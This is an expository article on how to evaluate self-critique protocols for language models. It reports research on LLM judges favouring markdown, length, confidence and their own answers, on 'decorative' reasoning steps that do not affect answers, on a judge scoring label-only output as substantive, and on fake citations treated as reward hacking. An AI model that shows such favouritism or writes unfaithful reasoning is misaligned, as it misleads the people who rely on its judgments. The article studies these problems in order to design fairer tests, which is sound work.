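Researchers often use judge models because people can't read thousands of answers, but appearance influences these models too. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57 percent of the time on average. Four of the models preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time, and only GPT-4o was close to the human rate.

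The effect of length varied more. When one answer was longer but no better, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models tended to prefer it, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so anyone using a newer judge should test it first.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave clearly different scores to confident and hedged versions of the same papers, even when the review prompt changed. Critique protocols tend to add hedges, which alone could change a judge's score.

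Judge models may also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models did this, and it happened with and without a scoring rubric.

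There is some dispute about how to interpret such results. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-examined earlier experiments in which LLM judges preferred their own answers to better ones. The researchers replaced each of these answers with an equally weak one from another model, and the judges often favoured the replacement almost as much. They estimate that uncertainty about hard questions accounts for about 90 percent of the self-preference measured in those experiments.

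Uncertainty is a less likely explanation for the medical result, because judges that ranked answers at random would not, on average, place their own answers higher than other judges did. But Ansari and colleagues can't tell whether a model ranks its answers higher out of favouritism or because they match its medical opinions. Both are about equally harmful in self-review, since a model will approve a revision that contains a mistake it judges to be correct.

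Another problem with rating scales is that most scores end up near the top. When a judge model rated hypotheses from 1 to 5 in HypoArena, the benchmark that tested intelligence techniques, 95 to 98 percent of the ratings in scientific fields were 4 or higher. The same judge separated the models clearly when it compared their answers in pairs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that judges more readily call one answer better than give either a low score. Paired comparisons therefore detect smaller differences than ratings do, but a difference in headings can still decide the result.

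A coding experiment shows how far a judge's score can depart from correctness. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested prompting a model to treat its program as a hypothesis and try to refute it with severe tests. A judge model gave 10 out of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only the prompt's labels. The judge was also highly consistent, so repeating its ratings would not have exposed the problem.

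İşcan then ran unit tests on programs by a very small model, which made eight attempts at each of 164 problems. The figures are the share of problems that at least one attempt solved:

| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No added instructions | 34.8% |
| Headings only | 56.7% |
| Full refutation procedure | 56.7% |
| Equally long advice on good practice | 54.3% |

All three additions helped a great deal. The refutation procedure, which is what makes the prompt attractive, had no detectable benefit beyond its headings.

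### Whether the critique caused the revision

Suppose a model lists five objections to its draft and then writes a better answer. The objections may have led to the improvement, or the model may have done better simply because it worked through the question a second time. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this one step at a time in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. They slightly changed the numbers in a step of a model's written reasoning and measured how much the model's confidence in its final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered, because a step can seem unnecessary when other steps contain the same information. A step's score is the average of the two changes in confidence.

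On competition maths problems, about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, scored 0.005 or less, meaning that changing one of them moved the model's confidence by no more than half a percentage point on average. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. In some of them, the model appears to check its work. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check and left the check in place, but the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

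Other checks do seem to matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines reasoning steps that models explicitly corrected. The corrections raised the share of correct steps from 64 to 84 percent. Models used 20 percent of the corrected steps to reach a correct final answer, compared with 5 percent of the originals.

These studies examine the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In self-review, the critique is part of the prompt for the revision, so its influence is easier to test. Researchers can have the model revise the same draft with the critique of that draft, with no critique, and with a critique of a different draft, then compare the results.

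Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, ran the first two of these conditions with two small models on five sets of maths problems. Including the critique improved results in nine of the ten comparisons, by 1.2 to 6.7 percentage points, and made no difference in the tenth. This is some evidence that the critiques contributed, although the largest gains were on sets so small that a single problem was worth about three points. Writing a critique also takes an extra model call, and the added computation may explain part of the gain.

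A good critique can also fail to change the answer. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites research in which models kept wrong answers even after receiving targeted critiques from a reviewer that had seen the correct answers.

The manager can run a small version of this test. If the critique lists missing monthly message counts as a problem, the manager can replace that with missing staff numbers and ask for a new revision. If the new revision still covers message counts and contains nothing about staff, the written critique probably had little effect on it.

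### The design of a fair test

To find out whether a protocol improves answers, researchers should store a set of drafts and use the same ones in every arm of the experiment. Six arms separate the main explanations for an improvement:

| Arm | What the model does | What comparing it with the protocol shows |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing, so the draft stands | Whether the protocol helps at all |
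| "Check your work" | Reviews the draft after a one-line instruction | Whether the steps add anything to a simple request |
| Filler | Follows an equally long prompt with no useful critique steps | Whether the content of the steps matters |
| Protocol | Follows the steps in the session where it wrote the draft | – |
| Fresh-session reviewer | Follows the same steps in a new session | Whether the earlier conversation interferes |
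| Repeated sampling | Answers the question several times and takes a vote | Whether new answers are a better use of the money |

The filler prompt should produce a critique as long as the protocol's, with as many headings. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a similar control. One of its prompts adds only "Be specific and detailed," to separate the effect of asking for citations from the effect of asking for a longer answer. For the customer support draft, the filler could be five questions about tone, spelling and layout.

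Bilal and colleagues' main comparison is between eight attempts with repeated critique and a vote among eight attempts without it. Each attempt with critique takes 13 calls to the model, one for the first answer and three for each of four rounds of revision, so the comparison is between 104 calls and 8. They report the amount of computing separately, but the accuracy figures alone don't show whether critique is a better use of it than voting. To compare the two fairly, researchers should keep sampling answers until the vote has used as many tokens as the critique protocol.

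Some drafts should contain known errors and others none. The errors should mostly be the model's own, because models correct planted errors more easily. Some of the correct drafts should be easy to object to. Suppose the company had chosen at random which teams got the software first, and only those teams became faster. "The software cut reply times" would then be a sound conclusion, and a protocol that led the model to withdraw or weaken it would have made a correct draft worse.

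An answer key or a set of tests should decide which final answers are right. If people have to decide, they should see only the final answer, in plain formatting, and not the critique or the name of the arm. The report should give each arm's fix rate, break rate, final accuracy and cost. Readers can use the fix and break rates to work out what the protocol would do for a model that is right more or less often than the one tested.

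### What a null result can establish

In the UK experiment on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), 9 of 25 analysts using the method chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of 24 in the control group. The difference and its 95 percent confidence interval are:

- Difference: 9/25 − 8/24 = 36.0% − 33.3% = 2.7 points
- Standard error: √(0.36 × 0.64 / 25 + 0.333 × 0.667 / 24) = 13.6 points
- Interval: 2.7 ± 1.96 × 13.6, or about −24 to +29 points

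These counts are compatible with ACH helping greatly, hurting greatly, or having no effect. The errors in the analysts' probabilities are stronger evidence against a large benefit, because they contain more information than a count of right and wrong choices.

A five-point gain would be worth having, but detecting one takes far more people. For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the number needed in each group is

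(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true success rates. For a rise from 33.3 to 38.3 percent, this comes to about 1,440 analysts per group, or 2,880 in total.

Experiments on models can be smaller because every draft can go through every arm. Only drafts that end up right in one arm and wrong in the other help show which arm is better. If 10 percent of drafts end up right only with the protocol and 5 percent only with "check your work", about 470 drafts are enough to detect the five-point difference. If the shares are 15 and 10 percent, detecting the same difference takes about 780 drafts.

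If a test uses 300 wrong drafts and 300 correct ones, and review fixes 20 percent of the wrong drafts and breaks 2 percent of the correct ones, the margins of error are about 4.5 points for the fix rate and 1.6 points for the break rate. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, the uncertainty in the fix rate shifts the estimate of final accuracy by only about 0.5 points either way, while the uncertainty in the break rate shifts it by about 1.4. Testing more correct drafts would therefore improve the estimate most.

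A large sample doesn't help if the model has little room to improve. İşcan also tried the refutation prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 95.1 percent of 163 coding problems without it. Even a perfect prompt could have added only 4.9 points, less than the five-point gain İşcan was looking for.

On the small model, which had plenty of room to improve, the full procedure and the bare headings tied overall. They gave different results on 24 problems, and each did better on 12 of them. The 95 percent interval for the difference is about −6 to +6 points, so the procedure almost certainly adds far less than the 22 points that the headings added, but it could still add five.

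*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) reports a similar result for code repair. Small models solved 10 of 40 hard tasks when the prompt contained information about their earlier errors, and 12 of 40 when it kept the same form without that information. İşcan notes that this does not show that the two prompts are equivalent.

Showing equivalence requires setting a limit beforehand below which a difference would not matter, then collecting enough data for the whole interval to fall within that limit. If a difference under three points is too small to justify using a protocol, an interval from −1 to +2 points would be a good reason to stop using it, while an interval from −24 to +29 would be a reason to run a larger test.
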